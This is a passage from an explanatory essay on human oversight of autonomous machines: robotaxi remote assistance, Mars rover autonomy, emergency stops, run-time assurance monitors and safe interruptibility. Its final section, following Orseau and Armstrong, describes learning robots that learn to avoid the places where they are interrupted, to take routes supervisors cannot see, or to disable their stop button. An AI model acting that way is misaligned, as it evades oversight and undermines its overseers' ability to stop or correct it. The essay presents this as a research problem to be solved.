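On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a person at a remote centre to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog.

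In a filing with the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) gave more detail. It detected the first dark signals at about noon. At about 5 pm requests rose far above the usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm it suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to fetch the rest. Not all of the stops were due to dark signals, since the total includes ordinary traffic jams. (The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.)

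The supervision formula shows how an adequate staffing level can become inadequate within an hour. In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If an answer takes 30 seconds, an agent can keep up as long as each car asks no more than about once every 21 minutes. In a blackout, a car may reach a junction where the traffic lights are out every few minutes. If each car asks every 5 minutes, an agent can handle only 10 cars. The 30 seconds and the 5 minutes are assumptions, because Waymo has not published the real values. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

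According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so an agent might have to free one before another could move. The formula does not account for this because it treats every machine as independent.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the phone. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. In one case, a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A fire crew on its way to another call found a Waymo car blocking the street, and its dispatcher was also put on hold.

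The cars were mostly doing what Waymo had designed them to do. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him. Each waiting car needed an answer within a minute or two, but the company had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge. It started calling some cars back at about 3 pm, but only because its own buildings had lost power. Nobody at the company seems to have treated the dark signals as a warning about the remote centre.

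Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so it can notice them sooner. It can also mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the agents' workload by removing some of their checks. The company says it introduced those checks as an early precaution. Dropping them may well be right, but outsiders cannot judge this without knowing how often an agent's answer changed what a car did.

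California regulators addressed the telephone queue by requiring companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The state adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). A response that fast would have spared a dispatcher most of those 53 minutes, although answering a call does not by itself move a car.

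### A prompt answer can be wrong

Suppose the company hires enough agents and every request gets an answer in seconds. The machine can still receive a bad one.

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus.

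The car had stopped, so there was ample time. Investigators have not yet explained why the agent gave that answer. The agent may have had an outdated or unclear picture, or may have been hurrying through a queue. Every company had assured Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it.

The case also shows that an approval gate, software that holds back an action until someone allows it, can establish little by itself. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a layer of software between a robot's planning and its movements. It checks each proposed action against written rules, monitors the action while it runs and lets a human override it. In 1,000 simulated trials it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, it cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from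 100% to 22.2%.

Those results are useful for the gate, but the trials were simulations and did not measure the judgement of a person who has to approve a request. In Austin the gate worked, in that the car waited until a human had answered, but the car then drove past the children.

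## Shifting control between human and machine during a mission

The Waymo car in Austin drove itself to the school bus, stopped and sent a question to a remote agent, then drove on by itself once it had an answer. This is variable autonomy, a division of labour between human and machine that shifts during a mission. The shift can be large or small. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a team of exploration robots works alone wherever possible, but an operator can steer one robot directly, send it to a chosen spot, or tell it where to place an instrument. If a robot needs this last instruction, it pauses its plan until the operator answers.

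### Why a fixed level fits badly

Designers of cars and factory machines usually settle on one level of autonomy, or two or three to switch between, before the machine goes into use. Beyerer and colleagues think this suits roads and factories, which are mostly regular, but not disaster sites. Their example is a scouting robot that crosses open, flat ground by itself and then reaches collapsed buildings, where it needs more help. A single fixed level of autonomy would either waste the operator's attention on the flat ground or get the robot into trouble in the rubble.

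The communication link also changes during a mission. At the second level of *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, the software can diagnose a fault and devise a repair, but an operator has to start the repair. That is sensible while the spacecraft is in contact with the ground. If it stays at this level while out of contact, it may devise the right repair but be unable to carry it out because no operator can approve it.

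Beyerer and colleagues therefore propose a sliding scale from remote control through step-by-step execution and shared control to full autonomy. The machine's position on the scale can change at any moment.

### From the order to the takeover

Suppose the incident commander tells the ground robot at the burning plant to find a gas leak in the pump hall. In the white paper's design, the robot and its operator would go through these steps:

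1. **Task understanding.** The robot links the order to its map and to actions it can perform. In some missions it also checks that the order came from someone with the authority to give it.
2. **Feasibility check.** This is the name in Beyerer and colleagues' English summary, but the German text is mainly concerned with whether the task is permissible. A robot may be able to enter the hall and still be forbidden to, for example because its motors could ignite the gas.
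3. **Planning.** The robot works out a route and a series of measurements, and checks whether it can complete each step without help.
4. **Execution.** It carries out the plan and keeps comparing the situation with what the plan assumed.
5. **Competence analysis.** Throughout the mission, the robot compares the abilities the task requires with the abilities it has, and allows for its current options and the rules it must follow. A robot that is good at exploring but has got stuck has no options left, so somebody has to steer it out.
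6. **Request for support.** The robot reports the problem and proposes a level of autonomy. The operator chooses the level.
7. **Takeover.** She takes over all or part of the task. To do this quickly she needs a current picture of the scene, which a separate component keeps ready for her.
8. **Learning.** The recording of the takeover shows how a person solved the problem. People decide afterwards which recordings to use for training, because some takeovers go badly.

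The robot may need help at any stage, from interpreting an order to assessing the result. If it closes a valve but cannot tell whether the gas has stopped flowing, it should ask for help instead of reporting success. Two further monitors check for ethical and legal problems. For instance, a robot that finds more casualties than it can carry must inform the incident command at once.

Most of these components did not exist when the white paper came out in 2021. The design depends above all on the competence analysis. The operator can step in on her own initiative, but the analysis is meant to free her from watching all the time, so she may well miss any problem it fails to detect.

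### When to ask for help

Beyerer and colleagues suggest that the robot could calculate its expected success and, optionally, compare its competence with the human's. A simple rule does both. The robot should ask for help when

*m* × *L* > *h* × *L* + *C*

where *m* is the machine's error rate, *h* the human's, *L* the loss from an error and *C* the cost of the delay.

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100, and the robot gets 8% of such decisions wrong and the operator 3%. If the robot acts alone, the average loss is 8. If it asks the operator, the average loss is 3 plus the loss from the delay. When the delay causes a loss of 2, the total is 5, so the robot should ask. When the delay causes a loss of 6, the total is 9, so the robot should act alone even though the operator makes fewer errors.

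Now suppose the robot wrongly estimates its own error rate at 2%. It calculates an expected loss of 2 from acting alone, which is less than the operator's 3 even if she could answer instantly, so it never asks her. If the delay in asking adds a loss of 2, each decision has an expected loss of 8 when it could have been 5, and the operator gets no sign that anything is wrong. A robot that overestimates its error rate also does harm, because it asks when it should act, but the operator will at least notice the stream of requests.

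The rule also requires the error rate in the robot's current situation. An average of 8% could mean 2% on open floor, where the robot makes four-fifths of its decisions, and 32% in rubble. If each delay counts as a loss of 6, a robot that never asks the operator loses 8 per decision and one that always asks loses 9. A robot that asks only in rubble loses an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, provided the operator's error rate stays at 3% there. This is a strong argument for variable autonomy, but the gain disappears if the robot mistakes rubble for open floor.

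*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) makes a similar comparison over a whole mission and allows for a person failing to step in when she should. In its model, a human who tries to take over without a request from the machine incurs a switching cost but succeeds only with probability *p*. The takeover is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the switching cost divided by *p*. With a switching cost of 2, an operator who always follows through should step in for a benefit above 2, but one who follows through half the time needs a benefit above 4. On the task of holding a drone's altitude, this method had a lower cost than leaving either the human or the machine permanently in control. Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated *p* on real operators, so the model supports the form of the rule more than any particular threshold.

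The answer may also come too late or not at all, as happened with the vehicle carrying the wounded soldier. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) says that designers must specify what a robot may do on its own in such cases.

### How well machines judge their own competence

Some narrow self-checks already work in the field. NASA's Perseverance rover can find its position on Mars by matching its camera images to a map made from orbit, but it does this on a processor with faulty memory. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover therefore runs the calculation more than once and accepts the result only if two answers agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026, the first attempt failed, the next two agreed, and the rover updated its position. Repetition catches random memory errors, but not a mistake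 that both runs share, such as an error in the map.

It is hard to know when to trust a learned model's confidence. Engineers can test a robot on many known tasks and set the confidence level below which it must ask for help, so that its errors stay under an agreed rate. But Wang and colleagues report that one method for deciding when a robot should ask for help is guaranteed to work only in the conditions used to calibrate it. The guarantee is therefore weakest in an unfamiliar building, where a rescue team most needs it.

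Wang and colleagues describe two other ways a self-check can fail. In the Inner Monologue system, feedback on whether each action had worked helped a robot recover from failures, but errors in that feedback could mislead its planning. And when glare wipes out part of an image, software can fill the gap with something plausible, but this does not restore the missing measurement, so the robot may need to look again from another angle. For such cases, Wang and colleagues recommend passing on the age of each observation and marking invalid estimates. This seems wise, since a robot has no reason to ask for help when its picture looks complete.

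Tests in virtual reality are more encouraging. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) cites work in which language-based methods helped robots decide when to act and when to ask. But a virtual world contains only the unexpected events that its designers included. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) reports that rovers on real planets can handle most routine driving but not abnormal situations, and that their onboard software does not adapt in real time to fundamentally new conditions.

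When a machine learns during operation, its error rate changes, which makes self-assessment even harder. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in hazardous environments*, Beyerer says that even an experienced operator struggles to tell how learning has changed a machine's competence, and that measuring the change is an unsolved problem.

### One message a day to Mars

The signal delay makes it impossible to drive Perseverance live, and the team usually has at most one chance per Martian day to send commands (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022, *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*). People therefore approve plans instead of individual movements. The planners study images, sketch a route, simulate it on a model of the terrain, check the commands and send them. They also draw keep-out zones around hazards that the rover cannot detect from the shape of the ground.

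For each stretch they choose how much freedom the rover has. It can follow the path from Earth regardless of what its cameras show, stop when it detects an obstacle, or steer around obstacles by itself. By December 2025 the rover had covered 75% of its distance in the mode with the most freedom and 23% in the one with the least. (Maimone and colleagues also write that over 90% of driving was autonomous, which doesn't match their own breakdown.)

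The rover can limit its own autonomy by halting. It measures its movement by tracking features of the ground from one image to the next, a method that has succeeded 99.83% of the time. In late 2024 it reached a 75-metre stretch with few features to track. The method failed 34 times there, accounting for 42% of its failures in the mission up to December 2025, and the rover halted on two drives.

For the third drive, the planners switched off the standard protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They thought this was safe because the ground had proved firm and, according to the design specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The failures continued for 26 metres, until the terrain became more varied and the tracking recovered.

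The rover's halt and the planners' decision to send it on were both justified. A rover that cannot track the ground cannot measure whether its wheels are slipping, and sand can end a mission. In 2005 the rover Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple, and engineers needed 39 Martian days to get it out. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009, and engineers never freed it.

Perseverance's driving software, like MCAS and Auto GCAS, follows rules that people programmed, but in December 2025 the team let a learned model plan two drives. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude chose the waypoints from orbital images and slope data. Engineers made only minor changes to the routes and ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover before Perseverance drove 210 metres on one day and 246 on the other. Anthropic's *Claude AI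 Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes one change, in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, where pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view. The reviewers could improve the plan because they had information the planner lacked, as the incident commander does when she checks the roll call.

Approving plans in advance works well on Mars partly because a halted rover can usually wait a day. Under water, radio is generally not feasible and sound is slow, as Albrecht, Braun and colleagues explain in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*. A current may also carry away a vehicle that stops to wait, so its plan has to include more instructions for what to do when something goes wrong.

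### Who may raise the level

Either the human or the machine can adjust the machine's level of autonomy. If the human does it, she can use information from outside the machine, but she has to pay attention. If the machine does it, she is free to do other work, but the adjustment is only as good as the machine's assessment of itself. A common compromise is to let the machine lower its own autonomy but not raise it.

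The rule limits the harm from a wrong self-assessment. A machine that underrates itself and hands over too early only loses some time, but one that overrates itself would give itself more freedom where it makes the most mistakes, without sending anyone a request. Banik and Hovakimyan's model has a similar asymmetry, in that the human can take control without the machine's consent, but the machine gets it back only if the human agrees.

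The Perseverance rover shows the drawback of a safety limit that a machine cannot change itself. Its software at first ruled out slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit that engineers had based on the worst case, driving in pure sand. For two months in 2024, steeper slopes and dense rocks made autonomous navigation impossible. People relaxed the limit after running simulations, and the rover later climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees autonomously.

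The Mars 2020 team also gave the rover more control over its daily schedule in stages (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). The scheduling software first controlled the rover for about half an hour with dummy activities, then for a whole day. In regular use, the software could at first shift activities but not reorder them, and later it could also reorder them and add optional ones. The team never switched on some functions because the benefit did not justify doing so. By January 2025 the rover had executed 257 plans this way, and no fault had forced the team to return to the old method.

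Taken literally, however, the asymmetric rule is too strict. A robot that slows down in smoke would need permission to speed up again when the air clears, and several robots doing this would soon overload their operator. It is better for people to set a ceiling on the machine's autonomy, so that the machine can lower and raise its autonomy below the ceiling and needs permission only to exceed it. Spacecraft already work this way when they are out of contact, choosing targets and adjusting instruments "within pre-authorised bounds", as *Space AI* (2025) puts it. Auto GCAS also follows this approach, since people approved its one manoeuvre beforehand.

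Lowering autonomy also needs a limit. In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, a machine that asks to hand over control keeps it until the human accepts. This is a sensible safeguard, because if the machine gave up control before anyone was ready, no one would be in charge of the task.

With these two changes the rule is worth keeping, though sometimes a person will die whom a machine with more freedom to act could have saved. Suppose a robot with permission only to survey a building loses its link and finds a casualty it could drag out. Under the rule it must leave him there. The commander can prevent some such cases by giving conditional permission beforehand, for example to move a casualty if the link is down and fire is close, but she cannot foresee them all. However, a robot that could grant itself permission would act on its own estimate that it can move him safely, when nobody could check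 whether its error rate was 2% or 32%.

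## Stopping a machine safely

The commander can also stop a robot altogether. This helps only if the robot can reach a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. A conveyor belt is in a safe state when it stands still, but a robot carrying a casualty down a burning staircase must leave the building before it can stop safely.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies to robot arms:

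- Category 0: the machine loses power immediately.
- Category 1: the machine comes to a controlled standstill and then loses power.
- Category 2: the machine comes to a controlled standstill and keeps its power.

Categories 0 and 1 are easier to trust because a machine without power usually doesn't need working software to stay where it is. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, allows both when there is danger but rules out category 2. That makes sense for most factory machines, but less so for some others.

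| Machine | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Brakes lock the arm, but it may drop its load | Usually the best choice | Holds its position while the motors work |
| Walking robot | Falls over | Falls over once the power goes, unless it has sat down | Stands while its balance software works |
| Aircraft in flight | Loses thrust, and perhaps its controls | Possible only after landing | Cannot stand still, but can circle until fuel runs low |
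| Nuclear reactor | Chain reaction ends, but the fuel stays hot | Core may melt if the cooling loses power | Safe while the cooling works |

The robot arm fits the standard best, but even an arm can do harm by stopping. If it has pinned someone against a table, it should back away instead of locking its joints.

A nuclear reactor can still be in danger after it shuts down correctly. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so cutting their power drops the rods and ends the chain reaction. But radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat, about 6 or 7% of full power at first and about 1.5% an hour later. For a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 45 megawatts after an hour. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The tsunami then flooded most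 of the emergency generators, the cooling failed, and all three cores melted.

### A robot that has to keep its balance

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Siemens of how to stop a walking robot safely. The robot, a Unitree G1, carried small cubes between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain on the open side detected anyone who walked in. A safety computer then sent a wireless stop signal, and the robot's balance software stopped it while keeping it upright.

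The robot needed 0.3 to 1 second to stop, far longer than the curtain or the computer took to respond. If one foot is in the air when the signal arrives, the robot has to put it down first, and stopping too abruptly can tip the robot over. Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, although their figures add up to nearly 1.3 if the wireless signal takes as long as the system allows. A person walking at the standard's assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second covers roughly 2 metres in that time. The curtain therefore has to be at least that far from the robot, and further if the robot may be walking towards it.

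The last step in stopping a conventional machine is a pair of switches that cut the power, and engineers can calculate how often these switches fail dangerously. In the Siemens example that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the rate is about 1.5 times per billion hours. Nobody has established such a figure for the robot's balance software, so Ding and colleagues do not claim that the whole system meets the standard.

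They tentatively liken the robot's stop to category 1, but category 2 seems closer because the motors have to stay on for as long as the robot stands. If the stop is category 2, it must not be used in an emergency, according to wenglor's glossary. A robot that knelt first could lose power safely, but kneeling takes time, and a person may already be within reach.

### The car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco came to a stop after a collision and did further harm by moving again. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody in it. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human driver in the next lane hit her and threw her into the car's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from reports that Cruise had commissioned:

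1. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her.
2. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, it set off again to pull over to the side of the road.
4. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made a wheel slip, the software detected a problem with the car's motion, and the car slowed to a halt.

She survived with severe injuries. Without the wheel slip, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

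The manoeuvre that dragged the woman was a safety function. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software made the car either stay put or pull over after a collision, depending partly on where the impact was. It misclassified this frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

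Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car had arguably reached this condition before it pulled over.

Cruise had staff at a remote centre in Arizona who could have told the car to stay where it was. The car sent them a request for help but did not wait for a reply, and by the time they connected, within five seconds of the impact, it was already pulling over. No one could have intervened in so little time. If the car had stayed put, the staff would have had minutes to look at the scene.

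In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately because people had criticised them for blocking traffic. Blocking traffic can do harm, as it did when an ambulance was delayed in the 2025 blackout. But after a collision that may involve a pedestrian, waiting a minute usually does much less harm than moving the car with someone underneath. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. Engineers cannot make the car stay put in every case, though, because it may have stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

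Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said that, with its update, the car would have remained stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove an assumed 50,000 miles a year, that rate would mean between one such collision every two years and almost five a year. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had since ceased business.

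### Switching while recovery is still possible

Run-time assurance lets a learned controller operate a machine only as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring the machine to a safe state. The backup may do nothing except brake. Many times a second, a monitor, also simpler than the learned controller, calculates what would happen if the backup took over now. The backup takes over at the last point where it could still reach a safe state.

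Qin and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, in which a well-verified controller can override one that performs better but is harder to verify. Auto GCAS works in much the same way, but it overrides a human pilot instead of a learned controller.

The main advantage is that engineers do not have to prove that the learned controller is safe. They have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. If the engineers retrain the learned controller overnight, that proof still holds, provided the machine brakes and steers as before. (A controller that keeps learning may also adapt to being overridden, which is a separate problem.)

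Suppose a driverless truck at the chemical plant travels at speed *v*, starts braking after a delay *t*, and slows down at a rate *a*. The distance it needs to stop is

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

At 10 metres per second, the truck travels 5 metres during an automatic delay of 0.5 seconds before the brakes act. It then travels 10 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 15 metres to stop. If a person takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the truck travels 25 metres before braking and needs 35 metres in all.

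The monitor can therefore leave the learned controller alone until an obstacle is 15 metres away. A person acting as the last safeguard would have to intervene at 35 metres, when the controller may be about to steer around the obstacle by itself. For the person to be able to wait until 15 metres, the plant would have to halve the truck's speed to 5 metres per second, at which the person's delay uses up 12.5 metres and braking takes 2.5.

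Where human intervention is too slow, the last safeguard has to be automatic, and people exercise their authority by setting its limits, such as how much distance to keep from a worker and what braking performance to assume. If a wet floor halves the truck's deceleration, the truck needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor is still set for a dry floor and triggers the brakes at 15 metres, the truck hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. People have to decide whether the truck should always allow for a wet floor, which makes it brake earlier than necessary on dry days, or rely on a sensor to detect one.

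A monitor also cannot protect someone its sensors have missed. Run-time assurance would not have helped the woman under the Cruise car if the monitor had relied on the same incorrect information about the collision.

### Blending instead of switching

A sudden switch can be disruptive for a pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, therefore blend the pilot's command with the backup's:

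command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

where λ = *e*^(−β*h*). Here *h* is the margin that would remain at the worst moment if the backup took over now, and β determines how early the blending begins. Far from the limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If λ is 0.5, the pilot asks for 4 g and the backup for 1 g, the aircraft receives a command for 2.5 g.

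Singletary and colleagues tested this in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 14 tests over five flights. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant height. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded to commands slightly late.

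On these flights, the system supervised a human pilot who tried to break the limits. That is a demanding test, but a learned controller may produce combinations of commands that no pilot would try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network under a related monitor, though only in a simulation of the same aircraft.

For a walking robot, the exact calculation is too complex. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether the robot could stop safely. They simulated stops from many points in the robot's movements and used the results, including which stops ended in a fall or collision, to train the network. In five test runs with a real G1 robot, the network identified 94% of the states from which a stop would fail, but raised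 a false alarm in 30% of the states from which a stop would succeed. In simulation, greater friction between the feet and the floor made the robot trip in new ways, and the share of dangerous states the network identified fell from 89% to 75%.

Sun and colleagues argue that a more cautious setting of the network, which caught over 99% of dangerous states in simulation, meets the requirements of the industrial safety level SIL 2. This is unconvincing because the share of correct predictions in simulation does not establish the rate of dangerous failures per hour of use. The cautious setting also raised false alarms in 38% of safe states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, write that the network alone does not provide the evidence needed for certification. Such a network may still prevent falls, but it lacks the simplicity that makes an ordinary monitor easier to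 verify than the controller it supervises.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

Learned controllers had already flown the X-62A in Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, during which the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights ended with mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph.

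Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI. The aircraft also had automatic "safety trips", which The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes as limits on how it could fly, protection against collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and restrictions on the use of weapons. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose ones.

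*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a planned formation flight using a neural network. Under the plan, run-time assurance handles collision avoidance while a safety pilot watches, ready to take control. If conditions go beyond what the planners foresaw, the pilots of both aircraft take over and end the test. The plan also requires good visibility and sets a minimum altitude to rule out hitting the ground.

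According to Kohler, the safety pilots did not have to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This does not cover the other flights, and neither Kohler nor The War Zone reports how often the automatic trips intervened, so the learned controllers may have flown well or the trips may have corrected them often. An official quoted by The War Zone says the campaign had no violations of the training rules, which is good evidence for the whole arrangement but weaker evidence for the controllers alone.

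The trips also made it easier to change the controllers. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the team could update an AI agent with flight data and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. This approach would be useful for other machines, as long as the protections do not change with the agent.

The VENOM F-16 flights and Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion tests had followed by 2026. Conditions in a real fight would be harder. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. It describes a DARPA programme, AIR, that plans to study several agents working with incomplete information. Incomplete information weakens run-time assurance, because a monitor without another aircraft's position cannot calculate the last safe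 moment to turn away.

### When the link fails

A safety pilot aboard an aircraft can take control without a radio link, but a remote operator cannot. If the link fails, the machine has to stop, return or continue according to instructions it already has.

The machine first has to detect the failure. In the Siemens cell, the robot halts if it has received no valid signal for about 0.2 seconds. Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four different ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging but can't rule out a rare fall. The time limit is a compromise. A short limit causes needless stops whenever the signal flickers, while a long one delays the response. A drone flying at 15 metres per second with a 10-second limit covers 150 metres before it reacts.

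Stopping suits a machine that harms nobody by standing still, like the robot in its cell. But a robot that stops on the only staircase in the burning plant blocks the firefighters. Many drones can fly back to their launch point by themselves, but a ground robot's way back may have collapsed. Continuing is better when interrupting the task would do more harm, as when an aircraft is about to touch down or a robot is carrying a casualty to the exit. Continuing is also normal for the undersea robot, which spends most of its mission without a link.

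The best response can change during a mission, so one setting is not enough. The incident commander might give the robot these orders before it enters the plant:

- On the way in, turn back after 30 seconds without contact.
- In the pump hall, finish the current gas measurement and then leave.
- With a casualty, continue to the nearest open exit.
- Never start an action that still needs approval, such as flooding the hall.

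The last order follows a principle in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* that a machine that loses its link should lose the permissions that depend on it but keep its ability to balance, brake and support a load. The paper also recommends keeping enough energy in reserve for a safe recovery. If the robot needs 15% of its battery to get out, it should turn back before the charge falls below that level, even if the measurement is unfinished.

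Engineers have to determine which of these responses the robot can carry out, but the commander should choose among them because she knows where her people are. She also has to tell the firefighters which one she has chosen, because they could otherwise meet a robot coming back down a staircase they thought was clear.

Somebody must also decide what happens when the link returns. In the Siemens cell, the robot stays halted after any stop until a person resets it. The same rule makes sense for a robot halted in the burning plant. The operator should look through its cameras before she lets it move, because a casualty may have collapsed against it while it was stopped.

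## Machines that learn from being interrupted

Stopping a learning robot can change what it does afterwards. A machine that learns by trial and error usually receives no reward after a stop, so each stop lowers the average reward for whatever it was doing at the time, and it may learn to do something else. A frozen model, which doesn't learn while in use, can learn this behaviour only during its original training or if engineers later retrain it on records that include stops.

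### The robot that stays away from the door

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example, slightly adapted here. A warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for fetching a box from the yard, because the company cares more about the boxes outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a worker stops the robot as it nears the door and carries it back. The robot can't tell from inside whether it is raining.

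A trip to the yard now earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even on dry days, though nobody wanted that.

Learning from interruptions could have more serious effects in a hazardous setting. If supervisors stop a robot only where they can see it, the robot may learn to take routes where they can't. Orseau and Armstrong also consider a machine that learns to disable its stop button.

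They warn that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted trips from the records is likely to introduce a bias too. If workers mostly stop the robot on trips that are going badly, the remaining records make the route look better than it is.

### Two update rules

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually acts as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a change in the learner's action. For example, a worker's signal forces a robot to stand still, and the software records "stood still" as the action taken.

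Whether that is enough depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, Q-learning updates the table like this:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × **max** *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Sarsa uses nearly the same rule:

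new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next situation, α sets the speed of learning, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The two methods differ in *a′*. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the robot takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next.

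Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is learning the value of driving to the door. At the door, fetching a box has a value of 1 and standing still has a value of 0.

| Method | Value used on a dry day | Value used on a rainy day | Learned value of driving to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sarsa | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Corrected Sarsa | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

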